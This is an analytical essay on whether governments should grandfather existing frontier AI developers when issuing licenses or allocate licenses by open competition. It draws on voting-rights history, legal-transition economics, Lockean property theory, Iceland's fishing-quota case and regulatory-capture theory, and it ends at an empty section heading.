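# Grandfathering versus open competition for frontier AI licenses

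## What grandfathering and open competition mean

A frontier AI license is official permission to develop AI systems at or beyond the current limit of capability. The authority that grants the license can later revoke it. A government that requires such licenses must decide who gets the first ones. It can grandfather the companies already building frontier systems when the rule takes effect (the incumbents), giving them licenses because of the position they hold, or it can hold an open competition, in which incumbents apply on the same terms as newcomers. The same choice would arise between states if an international agreement ever limited which countries may develop frontier AI.

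### What the license would permit

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) divides building a frontier system into three stages. A developer secures a large cluster of specialized chips, trains a model on it, and then deploys the model by using it or offering it to customers. Regulators could require a separate license at each stage. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to deploy it. Regulators could instead issue a single license before work starts, with conditions that apply through deployment. Or they could license only deployment, and refuse a license to any developer that had trained its model carelessly.

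The distinction between a license to train and approval to release is important for deciding who goes first. A regulator grants a license to train before there is any model to inspect, but approves release only after judging the finished model. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) offers a pattern for AI from nuclear power, where a company needs one permit to construct a reactor and a further license to operate it.

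*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons not to regulate only the release of a model. Thieves can steal a model before its release, or an insider can leak it. Developers use models internally and try them out on paid testers well before launch. A company may also never release a model widely, if it prefers to use the model to produce intellectual property and sell that. Anderljung and colleagues add in a footnote that a regulator could license either the activity or the entity. This distinction matters for grandfathering. A regulator would find it hard to approve releases by seniority, because every new model is new, whoever built it. An incumbent's advantages when the law changes are its staff, chips, record and place at the frontier, and these belong to the entity. The dispute over grandfathering is therefore mostly about the license to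 train.

### The proposals of 2023

The idea reached a wide public on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman first proposed a federal agency that would license AI projects above a set capability threshold and could revoke those licenses. He also asked for independent audits and specific safety tests that a model must pass before deployment, so his plan covered both training and release. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted models to be reviewed and approved before widespread deployment, as the Food and Drug Administration does with drugs. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules on particular uses of AI. Altman later told Senator Mazie Hirono that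 he meant his scheme for models approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, and not for the models of that day.

The white paper by Anderljung and colleagues followed in July. It suggested requiring a license to deploy models widely, and potentially to develop them, but warned that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. Its contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that would all have been incumbents under such a rule. The paper nonetheless acknowledges that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulator is expert, and says that those who design the rules should work against this. It proposes subsidies to help smaller organizations with compliance costs.

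Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reports that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced a framework for an AI law on September 8. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Licensed developers would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents.

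None of these proposals capped the number of licenses, which is probably why none has a rule for choosing between rival applicants. Critics still raised concerns about incumbency. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, argued in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) that a license is first "an act of exclusion", and that licensing the largest developers would enrich them. Smith, who thinks licensing may be worth having, warned that overbroad rules could lock in the dominance of a few companies.

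Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of 2023. A year after the announcement, AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* as proposed but not enacted. Altman's emphasis had changed by May 2025, when Fortune (2025) described his new Senate testimony as "worlds away" from his 2023 testimony. Mark and Scher, writing in September 2025, concluded that Congress would have to pass new legislation before any agency could run a licensing regime, partly because courts expect clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. As of late 2026, no US statute appears to require a license to develop frontier AI, despite that year's executive order and bills.

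### Where the word grandfathering comes from

In licensing, grandfathering means giving a license to an incumbent because of its existing position, without a contest. The word comes from the laws that took the vote from Black citizens in the American South. Louisiana's constitution of 1898, which History Matters reprints in part, required a voter to be able to read and write or to own property worth $300. It exempted any man who could vote on or before January 1, 1867, along with his sons and grandsons. Black men in the South could not vote then. A man had to claim the exemption before September 1, 1898, less than four months after the constitution's adoption, or lose it forever.

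Southern Democrats added such clauses to persuade poor and illiterate whites to support the new voting restrictions, according to the chapter *Guinn v. United States* (1992). Exemptions for incumbents can still reduce opposition to a new requirement, since they spare the people who would otherwise have the most reason to oppose it.

The etymological entry *grandfather clause* (2022) finds the phrase in a North Carolina newspaper of February 1899. By 1919 it was used in occupational licensing, when an article argued that any bill on engineers' licenses needed a "grandfather's clause" to spare hardship to people already in practice. Grandfathering has a similar meaning in AI licensing, and one of the arguments for it is similar too.

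The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the voting clauses in *Guinn and Beal v. United States* (1915). Oklahoma had amended its constitution in 1910 to require a literacy test for voting, but exempted anyone who could vote on January 1, 1866, or earlier, anyone then living in a foreign country, and their descendants. *American Constitutionalism*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, reports that only 57 of the 55,684 African Americans in Oklahoma in 1900 qualified for the exemption. Although the clause did not mention race, Chief Justice White held that it violated the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny the vote because of race. He could find no reason for choosing a date before that amendment except to evade it. The Solicitor General had similarly argued that if Oklahoma had chosen 1871 instead, the clause would have relied on voting laws from which the Fifteenth Amendment had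 already removed racial discrimination. The Court considered literacy tests lawful in themselves, but it struck down Oklahoma's entire amendment because it could not separate the test from the exemption.

The comparison with AI is limited, since Oklahoma withheld a constitutional right because of race and no company has a comparable right to train a frontier model. But grandfathering AI licenses would also rely on a cutoff date, the date by which an applicant must have done something to qualify. Someone who fails a reading test can, at least on paper, learn to read and pass it later, but can do nothing to acquire a grandfather who voted in 1866.

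### What grandfathering is not

A legacy exemption excuses existing products or plants from a standard that new ones must meet. Bunk's *The Racial History Of The 'Grandfather Clause'* gives the example of American health insurance plans that predate the Affordable Care Act of 2010 and in which customers may stay enrolled. People call this grandfathering too, but an exemption protects what a company has already made, while a license to train lets it make something new. A developer might have to put its old models through every new test and still receive its license automatically. Or its old models might be exempt from the tests while it has to compete for the right to train the next one. The EU's AI Act includes a temporary exemption of this sort, giving models already on the market extra time to comply.

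A provisional license grants permission for a limited time, pending a full review. The term doesn't specify who may hold one. Giving provisional licenses only to incumbents is grandfathering with an end date, and how much the end date matters depends on whether the regulator would turn an incumbent down. The statute's wording is also important. Mark and Scher advise regulators to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, because a company that already holds an entitlement can demand fair procedure before the government takes it away.

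The hardest case to classify is a neutral test that incumbents happen to pass. If every applicant must show that it can protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft by a foreign state, all the incumbents might pass and all the newcomers fail. This is not grandfathering, because a newcomer that built the same defenses next year would get its license. A requirement to have trained a frontier model before a given date is grandfathering, even if the statute calls it something else. Many real requirements would fall in between, such as a long safety record, which a newcomer can acquire only if someone first lets it operate. A test can also be neutral in form and still serve to exclude. History Matters counts literacy tests, which the Court in *Guinn* left standing, among the measures that together cut Black voting by almost two thirds.

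### Ways to compete, and why a cap matters

Open competition covers any allocation in which incumbents and newcomers apply on the same terms. In an auction, the licenses go to the highest bidders. In a comparative hearing, officials choose the best applications on merit. In a lottery, the authority draws names from the eligible applicants. An auction or lottery needs a minimum safety standard for entry, since otherwise a careless developer could win a license through money or luck. Under open qualification, applicants also face equal terms but don't compete with each other, because everyone who meets a published standard gets a license. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework is closest to open qualification.

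The choice between grandfathering and open competition matters more when the regime is capped, meaning the number of licenses is fixed. Without a cap, an automatic license saves the incumbent time and paperwork, and perhaps spares it scrutiny it ought to have had, but newcomers can still qualify. With a cap, licensing one applicant can mean refusing another. Each license may also yield a scarcity rent, the extra profit that comes only from the limit on licenses, in which case the authority is giving away something valuable.

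Radio regulators cap licenses because two stations on one frequency interfere with each other. AI has no such physical limit. Wheeler observes that AI algorithms "are not a scarce commodity like the airwaves", given how many models anyone can download for free. A cap on frontier licenses would therefore need a different justification, presumably that a regulator can supervise a few developers more closely than many.

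Suppose, for illustration, that a government issues five licenses. Four incumbents (A, B, C and D) and two newcomers (E and F) each want one, and all six meet the safety standard.

| Rule | Who gets a license | Who goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | A, B, C and D, plus either E or F | One newcomer |
| Auction | The five highest bidders | The lowest bidder |
| Comparative hearing | The five that officials rank highest | The applicant they rank last |
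| Lottery | Any five, each applicant having a 5 in 6 chance | An incumbent two times in three, otherwise a newcomer |
| Open qualification, with no cap | All six | Nobody |

With six applicants for five licenses, only one applicant is refused, so at least three of the four incumbents get licenses under every rule. Grandfathering changes who bears the risk of refusal. In an open lottery, each applicant has a 1 in 6 chance of losing. If the authority grandfathers the incumbents and draws lots for the fifth license, the incumbents' risk falls to zero and each newcomer's triples to 1 in 2.

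The result depends on the cap. With four licenses, grandfathering leaves none for E and F, while an open lottery would give each of them a 2 in 3 chance. With six licenses, every applicant gets one under either method.

The result also depends on the assumption that every applicant meets the standard. If D does not, five qualified applicants remain for five licenses, and any open rule that enforces the standard licenses A, B, C, E and F. If grandfathering also excuses D from the standard, D keeps its license and a qualified newcomer goes without. Legislators could prevent this by granting automatic licenses only to incumbents that meet the standard. D's license would then go to the second newcomer.

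## The case for licensing today's developers automatically

When licenses are scarce, grandfathering moves the risk of refusal from incumbents to newcomers, so its defenders have to explain why newcomers should bear it. They can point to the money that incumbents have committed, to a moral claim that comes from being first, to the need for incumbents' cooperation, or to the disruption that would follow if their work stopped. (Whether incumbents are also safer is a separate question of fact.)

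### Reliance on the old rules

The argument from reliance has three premises:

1. Incumbents made large, long-lasting investments while the law let anyone train a frontier model.
2. Refusing an incumbent a license would destroy those investments.
3. A government should not destroy investments that people made lawfully under its own rules.
4. Therefore the government should give incumbents licenses.

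Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to disclose its obligations in a prospectus before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The November 10 version listed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that about half of the total falls due through 2030. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) adds that the totals exclude another $150 billion to $175 billion in arrangements because they have no fixed dollar amount.

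These are mostly promises to spend, though, not money already spent. If Anthropic were refused a license, it would lose whatever it could not cancel, minus what the computing power is worth in other uses. An earlier draft of the prospectus listed planned spending of at least $518 billion over a decade. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled* (2026) reports that about 80 percent of that was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. That comes to roughly $414 billion. The draft also described deals with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, that Anthropic can largely cancel with 90 days' notice.

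The computing power would keep much of its value without a license to train. Anthropic told investors that its customers want more computing power than it can supply (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026), so it could use the chips to run its existing models. But customers may leave a company whose models stop improving, and the price of spare computing power would fall if a government refused several large developers at once. Anthropic would lose a lot of money if it were refused a license, though probably far less than $900 billion.

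In a well-known critique of the third premise, *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, Kaplow (1986) argued that uncertainty about government action is in many respects like other business uncertainty. Governments don't usually compensate a company when demand falls or a rival invents something better. They leave investors to weigh the risk, and investors who expect to bear a loss take more care to avoid it. A promise to protect them from legal change works like free insurance and encourages them to build things that a foreseeable law will make worthless.

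Suppose a data center costs $100 million. It will return $130 million if its owner may train frontier models there, and $40 million if a new law forbids this because the training is too dangerous. If such a law has a 50% chance of passing, the expected return is $85 million and the owner should not build. But if the owner knows that the government will grandfather existing developers, it expects $130 million either way, so it builds. The country then has a data center that wasn't worth building, and the training goes ahead even if it is too dangerous.

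The case for grandfathering AI developers depends largely on whether they could foresee licensing. Sam Altman proposed it to the Senate in May 2023. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which total about $252 billion, cover periods that begin in April, May and November 2026. Its prospectus also warned investors about government action. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models in June 2026, that Anthropic disabled both for all customers to comply, and that it told investors this could happen again. A company that knows of this risk can bargain for a right to cancel, as Anthropic did with xAI, or accept the risk in return for better terms. If it expects grandfathering, it has less reason to pay for the right to cancel.

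An opinion article on Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argues that Anthropic's non-cancelable commitments and pressure from public shareholders discourage the company from pausing development, even when its own safety researchers recommend a pause. It calls for Congress to require a federal license that includes the power to pause training, and for that power to override take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on the day the shares began trading that the company would take as long as safety required and would not bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Even if he keeps that promise, granting licenses on the basis of reliance would let companies strengthen their claims by signing more contracts before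 the law passes.

The best reply to Kaplow is from Shavell (2008), who argued that when people have already complied with an old rule, the benefit of making them switch to a new one may be smaller. In an invented example, an old safety device costs $20 million and prevents $80 million of harm, while a new one costs $30 million and prevents $95 million. A newcomer should buy the new device because its net benefit is $65 million, compared with $60 million for the old one. An incumbent that already owns the old device would pay $30 million to prevent only another $15 million of harm. The law should therefore require only newcomers to buy the new device, even if everyone expected the rule.

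This is a good argument for a legacy exemption. It could justify sparing an existing data center an expensive rebuild, for example, if its security is nearly as good as the new standard requires. It doesn't show that the center's owner should get permission to train the next model ahead of an equally safe rival. Legacy exemptions also have drawbacks. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required pollution controls on new power plants but exempted existing ones, which made it more attractive to keep old plants running. Some that had seemed close to retirement in 1970 were still operating 45 years later.

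A government that still wants to protect reliance has other ways to do it. Kaplow (2003) compares grandfathering with compensation, delayed or partial implementation, and immediate implementation. Compensation can match the loss, but a license may be worth much more than the loss. If refusal would cost a company $20 billion and a scarce license is worth $50 billion, grandfathering gives it $30 billion more than reliance could justify. Delay gives a company time to renegotiate contracts and find other uses for its chips. Anthropic could probably get through a delay. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026 and expected about $79.4 billion more from its share sale. The total is about three times the commitments due in the year to September 2027.

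### A moral claim from being first

Reliance is about losses. Someone might instead think that incumbents deserve their place because they developed the field when it was open to anyone. The philosophical version of this idea descends from John Locke, who held in the seventeenth century that a person can come to own unowned land by working it:

1. Whoever puts labor into a resource that nobody owns acquires a claim to go on using it, provided that enough, and as good, remains for others.
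2. Incumbents put their labor into frontier AI while it was open to all.
3. Enough, and as good, remains for others.
4. Therefore incumbents have a claim to continue, and a licensing authority should respect it.

The closest existing debate is about the right to emit greenhouse gases. A treaty that limits emissions has to divide a fixed total among countries. *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (Bovens, 2011) notes that many people favor equal rights per person, on the grounds that the atmosphere belongs to everyone, but makes a case for giving some weight to past emissions instead. *Harvesting the flow, without dipping into the stock* (Mevis, 2011) describes a lecture in which Bovens compared countries that had invested in a carbon-intensive economy with Locke's farmers, who gain a claim to land by working it. Bovens also stressed Locke's condition that the taking is just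 only as long as it harms nobody, which people who claim emission rights tend to forget.

*A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering* (2017) argues that Bovens's Lockean justification fails, although it defends grandfathering on other grounds. A chapter in *Having Too Much* also draws on Locke to divide the atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions, but it emphasizes his norms of equality and self-preservation. Locke's theory can therefore support latecomers as well as early users.

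Carl Knight's defense of grandfathering, in papers from 2013 and 2014, doesn't require a property claim. He argues that an extra unit of emission rights does more good in a country that has been emitting heavily than in one that has not, because the heavy emitter would otherwise have to cut back further and pay more to adjust. In his version, which he calls moderate, past emissions count alongside basic needs and the ability to pay. He also thinks the argument may matter most in dividing rights among rich countries, where one country's past emissions don't have to be weighed against another's poverty.

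Knight's reasoning carries over to AI only in part. A license probably would be more productive at first for a company that already has the chips and staff. But emission rights come in small units, so a moderate rule can give a heavy emitter somewhat more and everyone else somewhat less, while a company either has a license to train a frontier model or doesn't. Moderation would be easier if the authority rationed computing power and gave each developer a share. Knight is also concerned with the welfare of whole populations, for whom a sudden cut in emissions could mean hardship. The shareholders and engineers of a company denied a license would lose money and perhaps jobs, which gives them a weaker claim on a public resource, unless the company's customers also stand to lose benefits.

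The difficulty with the Lockean argument is its third premise, Locke's condition that enough be left for others. The condition is met when there are enough licenses for every qualified applicant, but then incumbents don't need the argument. When a cap leaves too few licenses, each one that goes to an incumbent leaves fewer for everyone else, so the condition fails in the cases where incumbents would need the argument to beat a newcomer.

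A defender could answer that Locke's condition applies only when someone first takes a resource. When today's incumbents began, anyone could buy chips and hire researchers, and training a model on public text doesn't use the text up. Locke's farmer still owns his field after others claim the land around it. This reply supports the incumbents' ownership of the models and data centers they built, but not a right to be one of only five companies allowed to train new models. That right did not exist before the cap, so nobody can have acquired it by working.

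A looser reading of Locke's condition allows an early user to exclude others as long as they end up no worse off than if nobody had excluded them. Newcomers shut out by a cap have lost the freedom they had before the law to train a frontier model themselves. They might gain enough in return from greater safety or cheap access to the incumbents' models, but those benefits depend on the licensing system as a whole, and newcomers could have them under a lottery too. To justify giving the licenses to incumbents, a defender would have to show that this choice makes newcomers better off than another would. A fee that incumbents pay to the public could help to meet the condition, but the incumbents would then be buying their licenses and would no longer hold them by right of first use.

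### Buying consent

An incumbent with no moral claim may still be able to stop the whole scheme. Companies can lobby against a bill or challenge it in court, and states can refuse to sign a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, needed the consent of countries that already had nuclear weapons. The argument runs:

1. A licensing regime will fail, or do much less good, if powerful incumbents block or evade it.
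2. They will accept it only if joining is better for them than staying out.
3. An automatic license makes joining better, and nothing cheaper would.
4. Therefore the government should offer them automatic licenses.

The first two premises are plausible, and the Southern politicians who exempted poor whites from literacy tests acted on similar reasoning. The third is harder to defend. Suppose a license is worth 100 to an incumbent after compliance costs, and blocking the regime is worth less than that. In the earlier example of a lottery with six applicants for five licenses, each applicant has a 5 in 6 chance, so the lottery is worth about 83 to the incumbent. The incumbent will accept the lottery if blocking is worth less than 83, so grandfathering changes its decision only if blocking is worth between 83 and 100. With four licenses, the lottery is worth about 67, and the range widens to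 between 67 and 100. A cautious company would value a gamble at less than its average payoff, which widens the range further, but an incumbent that expects to do well in a contest on merit would value that contest more than a lottery, which narrows the range.

If an incumbent does need a guaranteed license, it may not need a permanent one. Suppose a permanent license yields 10 at the end of each year and the company discounts future money at 10 percent a year, so that 110 a year from now is worth 100 to it today. The license is then worth 100 in total, with about 38 of that coming from the first five years and about 44 from the first six. An incumbent that could gain 40 by blocking the law would accept a guaranteed license of six years. If it discounted the future at 20 percent, and a permanent license were still worth 100, three years would be enough. AI companies expect their field to change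 quickly and their models to age fast, so they may well expect most of a license's value to come in its first few years.

However, the calculation only works for an incumbent that loses its power once the regime is running. A company that could have defeated a bill in Congress has much less influence over it after it becomes law. The company will have a license worth defending and can still lobby for an extension, but a government with working courts and inspectors can enforce the expiry date. Anthropic obeyed the export restrictions of June 2026 at once, even though this meant withdrawing both models everywhere, which suggests how strong a government's position can be toward a company on its own territory. By contrast, a state that can build data centers outside anyone else's reach has the same power to leave a treaty in the sixth year as in the first, so a temporary privilege secures only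 temporary consent. A treaty may therefore have to preserve that state's privilege for as long as the state can threaten to leave.

The government also has trouble knowing how much it must offer an incumbent to join. An incumbent has an incentive to exaggerate what it would gain by staying out, and officials who believe the exaggeration will offer too much. They may not need to offer any privilege if the incumbent wants something else. Thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. A company in that position would gain from a law that binds all its rivals, even if the law gave it no advantage over them.

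A rich state with no frontier developer could also block a licensing regime by hosting companies that want to escape its rules. Under the consent argument, that state deserves an offer too, whereas a small incumbent whose departure would harm nobody does not. Some people will also object that rewarding those who threaten a safety regime encourages others to threaten it. But a regime with a few undeserved licenses may still be much safer than no regime. That is a good reason to make the smallest concession that works, and a temporary license will often be a smaller concession than a permanent one.

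### Continuity on the first day

A government might need incumbents to keep working even if none of them could block the law:

1. A licensing law takes effect on a particular day, and officials cannot finish judging a contest by then.
2. If nobody may train models until the contest ends, useful services suffer, skilled staff leave, and officials have nobody to supervise.
3. Officials know who the incumbents are and can start to inspect them at once.
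4. Therefore incumbents should have licenses from the first day.

In June, customers suddenly lost access to Anthropic's two models until the government lifted its restrictions and the company could restore service. According to thezvi, Anthropic's revenue still grew, and was about 45 percent higher from July to September than in the previous three months. But a longer interruption might have done more damage, and people who depend on a model for medical or security work might have no easy substitute.

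Those restrictions, however, affected models already in use, while a license to train concerns models that don't yet exist. Training models and serving customers use separate shares of a company's computing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on computing, and Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27 percent of this went on serving customers. At least $5.9 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Serving customers also pays for itself, since Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after direct costs. A government could therefore halt new frontier training for some months while existing services carried on, and the halt would free chips for customers.

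The case for letting training continue is narrower. Researchers who cannot do their work may move to a company abroad, and a half-finished training run may be expensive to restart. Safety researchers could have no new models to study. Officials learn by supervising real projects, and could usefully start with companies whose methods they can already examine. These reasons support letting incumbents continue training during the competition. If officials need 18 months to write standards and judge applications, incumbents need provisional licenses for about that long.

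Continuity will matter just as much when the 18 months end, because staff could leave then too and customers will have come to depend on newer models. A defender of longer licenses could cite this as a reason for renewal, but the same would be true after ten years or fifty, so if it were enough, no incumbent could ever lose its license. It would also protect a newcomer that had won a license in the meantime, so it gives no special support to the original holders. Officials can deal with most of the problem by holding the contest well before the provisional licenses expire and letting a losing incumbent finish work in progress under supervision. They can also require it to keep existing services running or hand customers over in an orderly way.

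The greater danger is that officials miss their own deadline. Incumbents with provisional licenses can train models while newcomers wait, so each extension widens the incumbents' lead. Each extension also lets them sign more contracts, which they can cite as evidence that they have relied on their licenses. Iceland's fishing rules show how a temporary preference can become permanent in this way.

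### The Icelandic fishing case

By the 1970s Iceland's fishing fleet could catch more than its waters could yield (UN Human Rights Committee, 2003). In the 1980s the government limited the catch of the main species and divided it into quotas, which it gave free to the owners of vessels that had fished for those species between November 1980 and October 1983. The rule was temporary at first. The Fisheries Management Act of 1990 made the quotas permanent and let holders sell or lease them, although its first article declared the fish stocks the common property of the nation.

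In 1998, according to the abridged decision in ICSF (2021), a publication for fishworkers, Erlingur Sveinn Haraldsson and Örn Snævar Sveinsson, two fishermen in Iceland, set up a company with a third man and bought a boat with a general fishing permit. The permit allowed them to fish commercially, but they had come too late to be given quota. To catch the valuable species they had to lease it from existing holders, which they found ruinously expensive. They argued that Iceland had donated its most important resource to a privileged group, and that fishermen were paying this group for access to something the nation owned. In 2001 they told the fisheries ministry that they would fish without enough quota to bring the question to court, and then they did.

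Iceland's courts convicted the two men. According to InforMEA's *Fagrimuli case*, they claimed that the quota rules violated their constitutional rights to equality and freedom of occupation, but the Supreme Court relied on an earlier judgment to uphold the Act. They then complained to the Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 26 of the Covenant forbids discrimination on grounds that include race, sex and property.

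The Committee decided *Haraldsson and Sveinsson v. Iceland* in October 2007, and found for the fishermen by twelve votes to six. It held that the law separated people who had operated vessels in the early 1980s from people who had not, which was equivalent to a distinction by property. The majority accepted that protecting the fish was a legitimate aim, that any quota system favors the holders to some extent, and that past fishing may have been a reasonable test as a temporary measure. But it found it unreasonable that the preference had become permanent, and that holders who stopped fishing could sell or lease their quotas at market prices. The majority thought unused quotas should have returned to the state, which could have given them to new holders by fair criteria.

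The dissenters believed the majority had underrated the state's reasons. Elisabeth Palm thought Iceland needed a stable system and that its democratic institutions had struck a careful balance between the general interest and that of individual fishermen. Yuji Iwasawa emphasized the wide discretion states have in regulating their economies. Foreseeability also gives the dissenters some support, because the two men bought their boat eight years after the Act and could have known what quota would cost, much as Kaplow would expect an investor to anticipate a change in the law. But a rule can be foreseeable and still be unfair, and a newcomer to a capped AI industry would be in the same position however well it understood the statute.

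The decision is a useful test for AI licensing, although it would not bind the governments most likely to need one. The Committee's views are not court judgments, and the United States has never accepted its procedure for individual complaints. Iceland's statute also declared the fish to be common property, and no law does the same for frontier AI. But a grandfathered AI license, like Iceland's quotas, would depend on whether a company was active during a past period. On the majority's reasoning, such a rule could be acceptable for a short time while officials set up a fairer system. It would be much harder to defend if the licenses had no end date, or if companies could sell them.

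Iceland was slow to change its fishing quota system. The UN Human Rights Committee had recommended that it adequately compensate the two men and review its fisheries management (*Follow Up of the Human Rights Committee on Individual Communications*, 2008). One Icelandic commentator told Inter Press Service that the conclusion was clear "even if the argumentation is somewhat lacking", and that the quota system would be in chaos if the Supreme Court reopened the case and acquitted the men. The government told the Committee in 2008 that it could not overhaul the system quickly but would review it over the longer term, and it did not agree to pay compensation. In 2009 it opened a summer coastal fishery to small boats without quota, but the main system of permanent, transferable quotas remained. By then many holders had bought their quotas from the original recipients at market prices, so taking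 the quotas back would have imposed the loss on people who had received nothing free.

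## The case for open competition, and why it can still favor incumbents

When Iceland gave fishing quotas to established vessel owners, latecomers had to pay the recipients for access to a public resource. Supporters of open competition want AI licensing to avoid this. They hope that a contest will select better developers, earn the public what the licenses are worth, and encourage new companies to form. But an auction can still give the licenses to the same incumbents that grandfathering would, because they often have the most to gain from winning.

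### What a contest can achieve

Under grandfathering, officials never find out whether a newcomer would have done better. An auction chooses the company that expects the most profit. Cramton, Kwerel and colleagues (2011) explain in *Using Spectrum Auctions to Enhance Competition in Wireless Services* that this works well when the bidder who would serve customers best also expects to earn the most, but badly when an incumbent bids mainly to keep a license from a competitor. An auction for AI licenses would also work badly if a developer's profits did not reflect the harm its models might do to other people.

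Officials in a comparative hearing could consider safety directly, but they would also have to predict which developers will do well. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, doubt that anyone can. Leading experts disagree about how the field will progress, and Goldstein and Salib think the only way to find out who is right is to let many companies make big bets, most of which will fail. Their argument supports a high cap, or no cap, more than it supports any particular way of awarding a few licenses.

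Auctioning licenses can let the public collect the scarcity rent, which is the extra profit each license earns because the number of licenses is capped. Suppose each of five licenses yields $3 billion a year in profit, but would yield only $1 billion if every qualified company could have one. The scarcity rent is $2 billion a year per license, or $10 billion in total, and customers pay it through higher prices. If the government grandfathers incumbents, their shareholders keep the rent. If it auctions the licenses and enough companies compete, most of the rent goes to the public. The auction doesn't lower prices, though, because the cap still limits the number of sellers.

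Goldstein and Salib cite work by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who won the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, on how innovation needs enough competition to motivate companies and enough profit to reward them. Letting developers keep the scarcity rent from grandfathered licenses could help pay for research. But they would receive that rent even if they stopped inventing, whereas a patent gives a company a temporary monopoly because it has invented something.

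Finally, competition can keep the field open to companies that nobody has heard of yet. In 2017 Google had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had more money and computing power than any start-up. In Goldstein and Salib's account, OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it. If a government had capped frontier licenses in 2017 and grandfathered the leaders, Anthropic, founded in 2021, could not have received one. A single open contest that year would not have helped it either. To keep entry possible, the authority has to hold further contests or leave some licenses unissued.

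In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan add a concern about safety. If thousands of apps rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, a person it rejects once may be rejected everywhere. These are good reasons to want more developers, but five grandfathered companies make as many different models as five chosen by open competition. The objection therefore counts against a low cap on licenses more than against grandfathering.

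### From scarcity rent to entrenchment

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit. He thought a powerful industry would usually prefer limits on entry to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new companies that then share it. A cap on AI licenses could entrench the first holders in this way:

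1. The cap gives each license a scarcity rent.
2. Holders spend part of the rent on lobbying to keep the cap low and their own licenses safe.
3. Customers lose too little individually to organize against them, and many future newcomers don't yet exist.
4. Officials rely on the holders for technical advice and write rules that suit them.
5. Those rules make entry harder, which preserves the rent and pays for more lobbying.

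In the example above, a holder could spend up to $2 billion a year to preserve the cap and still come out ahead. If 300 million customers share the $10 billion cost, each loses about $33 a year, and few people would fight a licensing rule over that amount.

The fourth step can happen without corruption. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, says that companies in complex technical fields know much more than the regulator, so officials find it hard not to defer to them. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that this could start before any license exists. They regard lobbying for licenses as regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own interests, and think that if it succeeds, AI companies could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders.

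The government expected broadcasters to offer a diversity of voices, competition and fairness in return for their licenses. These expectations gradually weakened or disappeared at the industry's request, according to a Brookings article by Tom Wheeler, who saw the later part of this change from inside the Federal Communications Commission. The licenses had given their holders economic power, which became political power.

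Ball points out, however, that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. He worries more about other groups whose work AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and the healthcare industry. They could use a central regulator to slow AI down, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to review a model's output. But unlike Wheeler's broadcasters, technology companies mostly had no licenses to defend, so their past restraint is weak evidence of how they would behave once a cap made their licenses valuable. The groups Ball describes could even become their allies, since both might want a low cap.

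None of the five steps depends on how a company got its license. An auction winner has as much reason to defend the cap as a grandfathered incumbent does. It will have less money to do so because it has paid the public for the rent, but it can complain that the government sold it a scarce license and then issued many more. Iceland faced a similar problem with people who had bought their quotas at full price.

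Falling training costs could weaken the barrier to entry. Kapoor and Narayanan report that training an image classifier to a given standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They expect this trend to put any fixed level of capability within reach of too many people to police, so licensing would delay its spread by a few years at most. Incumbents would then be less entrenched, but only because the licensing system no longer worked.

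### Does it matter who gets the licenses first?

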